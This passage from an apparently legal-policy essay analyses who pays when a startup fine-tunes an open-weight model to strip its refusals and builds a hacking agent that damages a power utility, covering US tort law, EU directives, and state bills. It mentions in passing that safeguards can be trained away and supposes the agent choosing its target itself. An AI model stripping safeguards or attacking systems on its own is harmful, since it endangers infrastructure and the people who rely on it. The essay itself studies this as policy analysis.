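- Could D have released the model more cautiously, for example by giving it to companies that defend critical infrastructure first, and kept most of the benefits?
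- Were equally capable open models already available? If so, D's release may have added little danger.
- Did D know anything about M in particular, such as a request for help with removing the refusals?

The utility must also prove that D's carelessness, and not just its model, led to the attack. If D skipped a test, the utility must show that the results would have made D withhold the weights or release them differently. Weil thinks this will often be very hard, because nobody can trace a model's behaviour through its weights. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of reasonable claims. For instance, some courts presume that a person would have heeded a warning the maker failed to give.

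If the agent chose by itself to target the power company, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. He doesn't explain how this would work when two companies have trained the model. The inference seems stronger against M, which made the last changes and could test the finished agent, unless D's unmodified model had the same tendency.

The table uses the earlier shares of 25 percent for D and 75 percent for M where both were careless, and assumes that the court assigns no fault to U.

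| Who was careless | D pays | M pays | The utility bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only M | nothing | $20 million | $1.98 billion |
| Only D | $2 billion | nothing | nothing |
| Both, with several-only liability | $500 million | $20 million | $1.48 billion |
| Both, with joint and several liability | $1.98 billion | $20 million | nothing |
| Neither | nothing | nothing | $2 billion |

Some states would let the court assign part of the fault to U, even though nobody can find him. If U's share were 80 percent and D's 5 percent, D would owe only $100 million under several-only liability, despite having been careless.

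## How European law treats those who modify a model

Two European Union laws contain rules on modified AI models, which American law still lacks. A new product liability law covers who must compensate people hurt by defective software, and the AI Act covers who must document a model and manage its risks. Each has its own test for when a modifier takes on the original developer's duties, and a modifier could meet one test without meeting the other.

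### Who can claim, and for what

The product law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive. A directive sets results that member states must achieve through their own laws, and they have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws for this one. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products. If D released its model in Europe in November 2026, the old rules would govern D's liability for that model even if M built its agent in 2027.

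The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) imposes strict liability on manufacturers of defective products and counts software as a product, which settles a question that American law has left open. According to the recitals in the final draft, software is a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it through the cloud, and a developer of AI systems is a manufacturer. The recitals also say that information and "mere source code" are not products. D might argue that a file of weights is only information, but this looks weak, because a computer can do damage by running the weights.

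Under the directive, only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of personal data files. The utility is a company, so it can't recover its $2 billion of damage. If the attack happened in Europe and also caused a blackout that injured residents and ruined their belongings, at a cost of $100 million, the residents could claim.

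Claimants would have to prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their losses. The directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to hand over evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. These rules partly answer the complaint that victims can't see what a developer does internally.

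It is harder to say whether a hacking agent is defective if it hacks a system without permission. The residents would argue that people are entitled to expect such an agent to check for permission. M would reply that it worked as designed and that U misused it. The recitals support M's argument, because they limit reasonably foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour. But if the residents prove a defect, U's crime doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes them. The recitals give the example of a third party who exploits a security flaw in a product. That example fits the utility's control software, which U's agent broke into, better than the agent itself.

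### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or puts their own name on it. M developed its agent and presumably sold it under its own name, so M probably counts as a manufacturer even without a special rule for modifiers.

The special rule matters more for a company that retrains D's model and sells the altered copy. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as a manufacturer of the modified product. The rule does not cover a hobbyist who removes the safeguards and posts the result for free, with no business purpose.

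The European Union defines a substantial modification in two ways. If product safety law has a test for the product in question, that test applies. If not, the modification must do two things:

- change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee
- create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

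M's training would easily meet the second condition. Under the first, M's change might not count as substantial if D's risk assessment had predicted that someone would build hacking agents. Oddly, a careful assessment by D would then make it harder to treat M as a manufacturer.

M might prefer to count as only a modifier, because a modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that its changes did not affect. The manufacturer of a finished product, by contrast, is liable for defective components that it built in. If M manufactures the agent and D's model is a component, M is also liable for defects in D's model.

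### What the original developer still owes

The modifier's liability doesn't replace the original developer's. If both are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several, and national law governs contribution between them. The developer can't use a contract to limit its liability towards the people harmed, and a member state can't cap that liability.

D's main defence is that the defect probably didn't exist when D released the model, which could work if M's training created the dangerous ability. If the model could already attack networks before that training, the residents could argue that its safeguards were defective from the start because anyone could train them away. The directive excuses a manufacturer if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough to discover the defect (though states can restrict this defence), but D knew about this weakness and merely couldn't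 fix it. A better argument for D is that people aren't entitled to expect safeguards that no developer can supply.

The original developer can't use the defence that a defect arose after release if the modification was within its control. The developer has control while it can still supply updates, or if it authorised or consented to the change. If someone else fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's interface, the developer has control on both grounds. With open weights, the developer can't update the modifier's copy, so control would depend on whether the developer consented to the change.

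The wording of an open licence could therefore greatly affect D's liability. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone adding a component merely by making this technically possible or failing to forbid it. A licence that expressly allows anyone to modify the model goes further. If a court treated the licence as authorisation, D would be liable for defects that M introduced, much as if D had hosted M's version itself. The legislators probably didn't want this result, but the definition of control permits it.

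D's liability normally ends ten years after it places the model on the market, which is twice the period in the ARCH Act's rule for open weights. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. Victims whose injuries are slow to appear have up to 25 years to sue.

### Open-source models

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university released a model on these terms and M built it into a commercial agent, the residents could hold M, but not the university, liable for defects in the model.

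D probably can't rely on this exemption simply because it charges nothing. The directive treats a free product as commercial if the company supplies it in the course of business, and D may release its weights to attract customers to its paid services. The recitals say that supplying software in exchange for a price, or for personal data that the supplier uses for most purposes, is commercial, but they don't say whether attracting customers is enough. They also describe open-source licences as ones that let anyone run, change and share the software, so a licence that bans hacking agents might not qualify even if D's release were non-commercial.

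### The AI Act's compute test

The AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm, and regulators enforce it with fines. It assigns most duties for general-purpose models to the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the European market under its own name. Training D's model took more than 10^25 operations, so the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious harm across society. D must test the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt D from these duties.

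Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modification must cause "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk" (quoted in PYMNTS) for the modifier to become a provider too. The Commission, the EU's executive body, presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

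A modifier often won't know how much compute was used to train the original model. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, a modifier who can't estimate this should use a threshold of one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for any other. As of August 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* still gave the one-third threshold.

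A typical fine-tune falls far below it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Suppose D's model has 500 billion weights and took 10^26 operations to train, and M fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words. The fine-tune then takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 3 × 10^20 operations.

| Training | Operations | Multiple of M's fine-tune |
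|---|---|---|
| M's fine-tune | 3 × 10^20 | 1 |
| Threshold if M doesn't know D's figure | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 11,000 |
| Threshold if M knows D's figure | 3.3 × 10^25 | about 110,000 |
| D's original training | 10^26 | about 330,000 |

If a dollar bought 10^18 operations, M's fine-tune would cost about $300. Reaching the threshold for D's model would cost $33 million, more than M owns.

The Commission intended most modifiers to stay below the threshold. A spokesperson told The Stack (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*) that many European businesses adapt existing models and should not carry undue burdens for small changes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that even a modifier above the threshold only has to document its changes and the new training data, not the whole model. It adds that the guidelines don't bind the courts and apply only to the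 AI Act.

### Hacker and Holweg's test of compute and consequences

Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, who teaches operations management at Oxford, argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that computing power is a poor measure of danger. They were responding to a draft from April 2025, which already contained the one-third rule. A small amount of fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in ways its modifier did not intend, and a modifier can remove safeguards with very little computing power. The rule also can't measure changes that involve no training, such as new standing instructions or a connection to a collection of documents.

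One solution would be to treat every fine-tune as substantial until tests showed that the risks had not materially changed. Hacker and Holweg consider this consistent with the Act's focus on risk but too burdensome for small companies. They would instead keep the one-third rule and add "consequence scanning", in which the modifier would identify who might be hurt and assess how severe, likely and detectable each failure would be. A modifier that found a major new risk would become a provider, however little computing power it had used.

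Under this test, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would usually not make the modifier a provider, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might. Altering the weights to bypass a model's refusals would typically count as a substantial modification, so M's $300 fine-tune would probably make M a provider.

This describes the danger of M's work much better than the Commission's test does. Its weakness is that M would scan its own product and would prefer to find nothing. Hacker and Holweg would make modifiers document the analysis so a regulator could check it, but a company that skipped an obvious risk might not face questions until after an accident. They would let small companies use a simpler procedure without reducing those companies' liability.

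They also want the two European laws to match, so that a modifier who becomes a new provider under the AI Act automatically becomes a new manufacturer under the directive, if the directive's other conditions are met. They argue that the directive refers first to product safety law, and that the AI Act is the most specific safety law for AI. A single test would be simpler for modifiers.

Using the same test under the AI Act and the directive makes sense with Hacker and Holweg's test but could work badly with the Commission's. If courts used the Commission's compute test to decide who had substantially modified a product, almost nobody who fine-tuned a model would become a manufacturer on that basis. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification also concerns high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models, so Hacker and Holweg have to extend it by analogy. A court could decline to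 do so and use the directive's own definition, which depends on purpose and risk and doesn't mention computing power.

### Zhang's proposal

In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang (2026) proposes basing liability on fine-tuning itself. She argues that fine-tuning is "capability reconfiguration", an act that changes how the model behaves, what risks it creates and which uses it suits, and that the law wrongly treats it as ordinary use. She would assign responsibility according to who can control those changes.

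Besides control, Zhang's scheme includes a duty of care throughout fine-tuning, separate liability for the data, an objective standard for whether a new capability was foreseeable, and duties to disclose risks and keep records. It addresses biases that build on each other, capabilities that spill over, models deployed in settings they don't suit, and liability split among too many parties. She thinks the AI Act has begun to move in this direction and that China's rules on generative AI provide a foundation but no specific way to assign responsibility.

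An objective standard would prevent M from escaping liability merely because it hadn't thought about attacks on power companies. The proposal fits this case less well if D's model could already carry out such attacks, because M would then have changed the model's refusals more than its abilities. It also doesn't settle how much D should pay when M has control but no money.

### Whether scaffolding counts

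M also gave the model tools and a loop that let it act. Under the AI Act, this makes M the provider of an AI system built on D's model, not of the model itself. The compute test doesn't apply because scaffolding involves no training. The closest examples in Hacker and Holweg's paper are standing instructions, document search and customised chatbots. Hacker and Holweg would treat all of these as insubstantial changes unless the scan revealed a major risk, as it presumably would for a tool that breaks into networks.

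The directive's definition of a substantial modification doesn't require a change to the weights. M can probably be liable even if it didn't modify D's product, because it made a new product by combining D's model with other software. For a company that sells a finished agent, the difference between fine-tuning and scaffolding therefore matters much less under the directive than under the AI Act.

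### The residents and the utility

The table assumes that the residents can prove a defect, that M sold the agent commercially under its own name, and that the new directive covers both products. Every row except the last also assumes that D's release was commercial.

| Source of the defect | Who is liable | Residents collect |
|---|---|---|
| D's model, before M changed it | D and M | $100 million |
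| M's changes, outside D's control | M | $20 million |
| M's changes, within D's control | D and M | $100 million |
| D's model, released as non-commercial open-source software | M | $20 million |

Hacker and Holweg would find the source by running the same tests on the original and modified models. If M alone is liable, the residents lose $80 million. The directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money.

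The utility would have to rely on national tort law, which usually requires proof of fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it. In some countries, including Germany, a victim can also sue a company for breaking a law that exists to protect people like the victim. Hacker and Holweg think the AI Act is such a law. If so, the utility could sue D for failing to test its model properly. The compute test would leave M with no model provider's duties to break, though M would still owe ordinary care.

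Courts can also impose duties that begin after release. In 2013 Germany's highest civil court held that Google had to act once it knew that its automatic search suggestions were defaming someone. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same principle to AI developers. The original developer could comply by shutting down a copy of the modified agent that it hosts, but if the model's weights are open, a warning would usually come too late for the developer to do much.

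A member state probably couldn't adopt Trout's exclusive rule for claims like the residents'. The directive forbids national laws that exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, and Trout's rule would exclude M's liability by making only D liable. The same ban would stop a state from shielding D. The directive exempts nuclear accidents where an international convention covers the liability, but it has no such exemption for AI.

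## The case for shielding original developers, and the effect on open release

The European directive would stop a member state from shielding D against the residents' claims. No such directive binds American states. In 2026 the Illinois legislature considered a bill that would have protected the largest developers from liability for some of the worst harms their models could cause. The best-known argument for protecting them comes from Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and now runs an AI investment fund.

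### Ng's electric motor

*Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024) distinguishes a technology, which has many uses, from an application, which someone builds for a particular purpose. An electric motor is a technology, and a blender, dialysis machine or guided bomb that contains one is an application. Ng argues that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use of a motor, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, and the public would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs.

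Ng therefore thinks the law should regulate the blender, because a regulator who knows what a machine is for can work out how it might hurt someone. On this view, D made the equivalent of the motor and M made the equivalent of the blender, so the utility's complaint is against M and U.

He also argues that developers can't do what liability would require of them. Nobody knows how to stop people from fine-tuning the safeguards out of an open model, and users can trick even hosted models into giving harmful answers. He adds in Time that no technology provider can guarantee that nobody will misuse its product, and that the beneficial uses of AI vastly outnumber the harmful ones.

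In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, Ng told a U.S. Senate forum that the law should demand more from applications that carry greater risks or reach more people. He objected to rules based on a model's size, which he compared to regulating motors by horsepower. His approach would cover M's agent, but perhaps not very strictly. M might have only a few dozen customers, even though one of them was enough to cause $2 billion of damage.

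The comparison with a motor, like the one with the valves and pumps in *O'Neil*, works best if M added the hacking ability. A motor contributes little to a guided bomb's danger, because the explosive and the guidance system come from elsewhere.

Motor manufacturers are also liable for their own mistakes. If a badly designed motor catches fire inside a blender, the injured cook can sue the company that made the motor. Ng gives good reasons not to make D pay for every harmful use of its model, but they don't show that D should be immune when it was careless.

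### Why a developer might need more than a negligence rule

Supporters of a shield have to explain why negligence law does not protect careful developers well enough. The best answer is probably that courts make mistakes. Suppose D's release is reasonable, but there is a 10 percent chance that a modified copy will cause a $2 billion disaster. If it does, there is a 30 percent chance that a jury will wrongly find D negligent. D's expected damages are then $60 million, before legal fees. If D would earn only $50 million from the release, it will withhold the weights, even though the law in theory allows the release.

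A shield would remove that fear. The state could also offer it in exchange for safety measures. For example, a developer might agree to publish its test results if it could then release a model without risking the whole company. The effect of such a deal would depend largely on how demanding its conditions were.

### The Illinois bill

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 offered this kind of exchange. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, as the bill was titled, would have protected any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. The developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it:

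- did not cause them intentionally or recklessly
- published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model
- published a report at release that summarised its tests and what it had done about any risks they revealed.

A developer with a similar protocol could also satisfy these requirements by accepting the European Union's safety rules for general-purpose models or by letting a federal agency test its models.

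The bill's conditions for protection were weak. The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, but the bill set no minimum standard for them and didn't require the developer to test a copy with the safeguards removed. A developer had to describe how it would monitor a model only if it deployed the model itself, so open release would have involved less work than hosting. The developer also had to follow the protocol only until release, so afterwards it could be careless, though not reckless, and keep its protection.

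A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. Under this threshold, a careless developer could owe $900 million for a $900 million accident but nothing for a $1 billion one. A liability cap would at least have made the developer pay part of the larger loss.

The harm also had to come from someone using the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. U chose the target, so U's attack might have fallen outside the shield. If the agent had chosen the target itself, D would have been protected. Rhode Island's H 8052 would make D strictly liable in that case, provided M and U had taken care.

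M would have had no protection in either case, because it had never trained a model of that size. If the agent chose the target and both D and M had been careless, the utility could have collected $20 million from M and nothing from D.

### What became of the Illinois bill

Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Lior told Munis that proving intent or recklessness would be very hard, and that victims of highly dangerous activities usually have to prove less. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible".

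In May 2026 OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield. It said it had testified for the bill because of other provisions and had said nothing about the shield, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. That explanation is hard to accept in full, since the shield was the bill's central provision and the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". Later that month the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists no floor vote.

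OpenAI and Anthropic both supported another bill, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor says the law requires large developers to disclose how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks and to hire independent auditors. Illinois therefore got stronger safety requirements than those in SB 3444, without shielding developers from liability in return.

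### California's rule on derivative models

California had nearly adopted a very different rule in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against disasters, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused $500 million of damage. Its early versions also covered derivative models, meaning copies that other people had altered or combined with other software, no matter how much those people had retrained them. D could have remained responsible for a copy after another company had spent millions of dollars changing it.

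Legislators later added a limit. In the final version, anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of the new model and took on the duties. Otherwise, the original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the altered copy from creating an unreasonable risk of disaster. M's fine-tune used 3 × 10^20 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the computing threshold, so D would have had that duty for copies like M's.

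Early drafts had also required developers to be able to shut their models down. This alarmed open-model developers, who can't shut down copies on other people's computers. The final version limited this requirement to copies the developer controlled.

Fortune (2024) listed large technology companies, venture capitalists, start-ups and open-source organisations among the bill's critics. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Ng said that preventing such harm was "practically impossible for any AI builder to ensure". That would be a fair objection to a bill that required a guarantee, but the final version required reasonable care. In a Lawfare discussion, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that the bill roughly created a statutory form of negligence or product liability that the government could enforce.

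The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended the bill in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*. He pointed out that the strictest rules did not apply to training runs costing less than $100 million, which spared nearly all academic research and most smaller start-ups. He also noted that the bill did not give individuals a right to sue AI companies. The utility could not have used the bill to recover its $2 billion, though a court might have treated the bill's duties as evidence of what reasonable care required.

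Ng accepted that the dollar thresholds had improved the bill, but still expected developers to need many lawyers to comply with it. That cost would be hardest on developers of open models, who often earn little directly from them.

According to Kohler and Klaus (2024), the legislature passed the bill in late August and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. His objection resembles Ng's complaint about horsepower, and it doesn't settle whether D should be liable for what M did. Because of the veto, nobody learned whether developers would have stopped publishing weights under such a rule.

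### The open-weight letter

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on Microsoft's website. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, joined over the first weekend, and that Anthropic did not sign.

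The signatories argue that open models let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without paying for their own training runs. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Open models also let many outsiders look for flaws, and give network defenders tools comparable to their attackers'.

The letter's signatories accept that a developer loses control of its weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". The letter does not mention liability. In principle, liability fits that request quite well, because a company pays damages only after someone has suffered a real loss, but the threat of having to pay can prevent a release as effectively as a ban.

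Many signatories would also be modifiers under the rules being debated. If the law shielded D, start-ups that adapt its model would keep their access to it but would face victims' claims alone. Ng's motor rule likewise protects the motor maker but leaves the blender maker exposed to liability. Nvidia has a different interest because it sells chips to people who run models, whoever developed them.

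Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he wanted to ban open weights. In a position statement, Anthropic calls for safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei's main concern there is biology, because someone might use a model to make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years. Ng told the Senate forum that defenders usually have the advantage in computer security because they can repair the flaws AI finds, but he made an exception for targets much weaker than their attackers, such as a regional bank facing a foreign state. A power company with old control software could be in the same position.

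### What open-source groups changed in California

Open-source developers have persuaded legislators to write rules that suit them better. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a 2025 California law that requires operating system providers to collect users' ages and pass an age range to apps. That is practical for Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers who maintain a free operating system may have no user accounts. After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the rules in a 2026 bill. The revised version excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets people copy, share and modify it, and makes clear that the rules do not cover people who only write components.

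Slater concludes that a developer's duties should reflect what it knows and controls. This supports treating an open-weight developer differently from a company that hosts a model. California could exempt volunteers from age checks without losing much, because the large companies that supply most phones and computers can still do them. But if a state exempted D from liability, the only defendant left would be M, which can't pay for the damage.

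### How liability changes the decision to release

Before releasing a model, D can choose to publish the weights, host the model, or keep it private. The table adds a hosted option and a second model that would cause more harm to the earlier example of D's $50 million open release. Figures are in millions of dollars, and under strict liability D pays for all the harm.

| | Open weights | Hosted | No release |
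|---|---|---|---|
| D's earnings before damages | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Benefit to other people | 500 | 200 | 0 |
| **Safer model:** expected harm | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Net benefit to society | 450 | 230 | 0 |
| D's profit under strict liability | −50 | 30 | 0 |
| **Riskier model:** expected harm | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| Net benefit to society | 50 | 190 | 0 |
| D's profit under strict liability | −450 | −10 | 0 |

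With a shield, D considers only its own earnings and releases both models openly. That is the best outcome for the safer model, but society would gain $140 million more if D hosted the riskier one. Under strict liability, D hosts the safer model and keeps the riskier one private, although society would benefit if D released the safer one openly and hosted the riskier one. This happens because D earns only part of the value its model creates, a mismatch Ramakrishnan points out.

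A negligence rule would lead D to the best choice for both models if courts judged each release correctly and D trusted them to. D would publish the safer model, host the riskier one and owe nothing for either. This is a strong argument for basing liability on fault, but it depends on judges and juries being able to compare benefits and harms that even experts can only estimate.

A developer that already earns more by hosting its model won't publish the weights under any of these rules. Liability matters most to developers that find open release only slightly more profitable than the alternatives, and to those that publish for research or reputation and earn almost nothing from it.

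### Who would lose if fewer developers published weights

Academics would lose the ability to examine the inner workings of the newest models. Ng argues that open models let academics find problems and propose solutions, so fewer open releases could make AI less safe. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Mackenzie Arnold, then at the legal research group Legal Priorities Project, suggested that Congress reduce this loss by supporting secure, subsidised platforms for open-source development. D could put its weights on such a platform for approved researchers without releasing them publicly.

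Small companies would have to rent more of their AI from the developers that host it. They could face higher prices, and a hospital or bank that can't send its records to an outside server might have to use a weaker model. M could still build its agent on a hosted version, but D could see what M was doing and cut off its access.

Many competitors of the largest hosted developers build on open models, so they would also suffer. Ng accuses some closed-model companies of lobbying for rules that would weaken open rivals. Amodei rejects that accusation against Anthropic in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Strict liability for open release would probably help hosted developers whatever their motives, because they can reduce their exposure by monitoring customers and open-weight developers can't.

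### Developers beyond the reach of the courts

Many of the leading open-weight models in 2026 come from Chinese companies. One of them, Kimi K3, performed nearly as well as the best American models, and Axios reports that its release prompted the July letter.

Suppose a Chinese company, C, publishes a model as capable as D's and has no property in the United States. If M builds its agent on C's model, the utility could win a $2 billion judgment against C in an American court and still collect nothing, because a Chinese court might not enforce it. C would then be judgment-proof in practice, even if it had enough money to pay.

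Strict liability might then lead D to withhold its weights while C continued to publish. M would switch to C's model, and the utility would be no safer. The Next Web similarly argues that restrictions on capable models remove the capability only from people who follow the rules. The public could even be worse off if D had tested its model more carefully than C had tested its own.

This objection is strongest when C's model is as good as D's. If D is a year ahead, withholding its weights keeps the most dangerous abilities away from modifiers for about a year, which gives utilities time to repair their systems. Some foreign developers will also have American customers, offices or bank accounts that a court can reach.

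Liability for modifiers is more useful here. M is an American company whichever model it uses, so a court can order it to pay for its own carelessness. M's assets would still be small, but an exclusive rule would remove even this claim against M, as in Tran's chatbot example. A shield for D would only let D compete with C on more equal terms. It would not remove C's models from the market either.

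### Stolen weights and published weights

A liability rule meant to discourage open release could also encourage it. Arnold warns that if developers are liable when their weights are stolen but not when they publish them, a developer might publish to avoid liability, since weights that are already public can't be stolen.

Suppose D earns $100 million from hosting a model but expects to owe $70 million because thieves might steal and misuse the weights. Its expected profit is $30 million. If D would earn $50 million from an open release and owe nothing, releasing the weights is more profitable. Everyone who might have stolen the weights can then download them, as can thousands of people who would never have tried to steal them.

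The risk is realistic because existing legal ideas fit theft better than publication. A court can easily ask whether D secured its servers properly, but it has few precedents for a company that deliberately gives away its dangerous product. To avoid rewarding publication, a legislature would have to make D legally responsible in some way for both, though a court applying negligence could still find a particular open release reasonable.

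### What is known about release decisions

Most claims about how liability would affect open release are predictions. Ng expected SB 1047 to discourage open models, and TechNet said much the same about Rhode Island's bill, but neither gave data on how developers had responded to earlier rules. Marcus showed in his reply how many developers SB 1047 would have spared, but not what the rest would have done. No study appears to compare releases before and after a change in liability.

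The evidence on how liability affects open release is indirect. Several companies that signed the July letter, including Meta and Mistral, have published weights while American negligence law applied to them, so the possibility of a lawsuit has not stopped open release. But no American court appears to have held a developer liable for someone else's modification, so these companies may consider the risk very small, and one large judgment could change their behaviour.

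The Next Web reports that Anthropic switched off two hosted models worldwide in 2026 after an export-control order required it to check users' nationalities, which was impractical on a shared cloud service. This suggests that a company may withdraw a model entirely when it can't restrict only some users. But the episode is weak evidence about how developers would respond to liability, because an order to restrict access is much more direct than a small chance of paying damages.

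OpenAI's change of position on SB 3444 suggests that at least one large developer does not consider a shield essential, although OpenAI mostly hosts its models and so needs one less. Better evidence may come from Europe once the revised directive applies to new products in December 2026. If developers keep publishing weights in America but exclude European users, strict liability might be part of the reason, though researchers would still have to separate its effect from that of the AI Act.

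### Thresholds, time limits and safe harbours

A size threshold is the simplest compromise. Arnold suggests limiting strict liability for misused weights to the largest developers, and SB 1047 and the ARCH Act use thresholds for similar reasons. A university that trains a small model then has little to fear from the law. But a threshold protects academics and small companies only as developers. Those that depend on D's weights still lose access if D decides not to publish. Size is also an imperfect measure of danger, as Ng says, since a small model trained for hacking could be more dangerous than a large general one.

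A time limit, such as the ARCH Act's five years from release, makes the risk easier to insure. Few victims would probably lose a claim because of it, since attackers will usually prefer newer models to a five-year-old one. It gives D much less relief in the first year or two, when the model is most attractive to modifiers and the risk of a large claim is probably highest.

The European exemption for non-commercial open-source software would help a university, but probably not D.

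A safe harbour protects a developer that meets certain conditions. SB 3444 was a safe harbour with very easy conditions, and it excused ordinary carelessness. Arnold instead proposes strict liability, but would let developers apply for protection from it. An agency could require outside experts to test the model with its safeguards removed, and approve an open release if the model added little to what people could already do. The developer would then know whether it was protected before it released the model, which addresses the fear that a jury will wrongly find it liable better than negligence law can.

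The agency would need staff who understood the models and could decide quickly, and it would sometimes approve a dangerous model. A legislature could limit the damage from such mistakes by making approval a defence only against strict liability. If the utility later discovered that D had hidden a bad test result, it could still sue D for negligence. If D had been honest and careful, the utility would have to seek the $2 billion from M, its own insurer or a public fund.

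## Whether original developers can foresee the capability others add

Even an honest, careful developer could misjudge what someone else would build from its model. All four positions require some view of what the original developer could have known when it published the weights. The ARCH Act's open-weight clause covers only reasonably foreseeable harm, and a negligence court would ask what a careful developer would have expected. Under Trout's rule, the developer pays regardless of what it expected, but its insurer has to set a premium before anyone has modified the model.

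The original developer can fairly easily foresee what kind of changes others might make. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) already describes how malicious users can fine-tune open models for harmful work or undo their safety training. The developer will find it harder to foresee how much capability those changes add. M's agent might be slightly better at hacking than D's model, or it might succeed at attacks that D's model always failed at.

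American courts usually ask whether a defendant could have anticipated the general kind of harm, and don't excuse the defendant because the harm was larger than expected. The size of the harm still matters to fault, because D has to weigh the likely harm against the benefits of release. In the earlier release example, society did best if D published the model with $100 million of expected harm and hosted the one with $500 million. If hosting always prevents nine-tenths of the harm, the better choice changes from publishing to hosting at about $344 million of expected harm. D therefore only needs a forecast good enough to show whether its model's expected harm is above or below that amount.

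### Early estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure many kinds of improvement on one scale. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations scores 50 percent on a test, and 60 percent once it can use a search engine. If a model without the search engine would need 5 × 10^24 operations to score 60 percent, the gain is 5.

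The figures come from other researchers' papers on models that are now several generations old. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. In one case, a model with 6.7 billion weights learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, and then beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions. Its gain was more than 20, and the training used about 0.1 percent of the original training compute. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent. M's hypothetical fine-tune, at 0.0003 percent of D's compute, would use a smaller share than any fine-tune in those estimates.

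The highest figure, more than 3,900, came from training a model to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic, because the test measured the same human preferences that the model was trained to satisfy. The same training produced no gain on many other language tests. A high figure can also just mean that extra training barely improves scores on a particular test. And the measure makes no sense for many agents, since a model without tools can't do the task at all, however long it is trained. This is true of M's agent, because D's model can't break into a network until someone connects it to one.

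A developer could have learned from this survey that cheap modifications sometimes matter a great deal, but the range of about 5 to more than 3,900 was too wide to predict how much one start-up would add to one model's hacking ability.

### Gains from scaffolding in 2026

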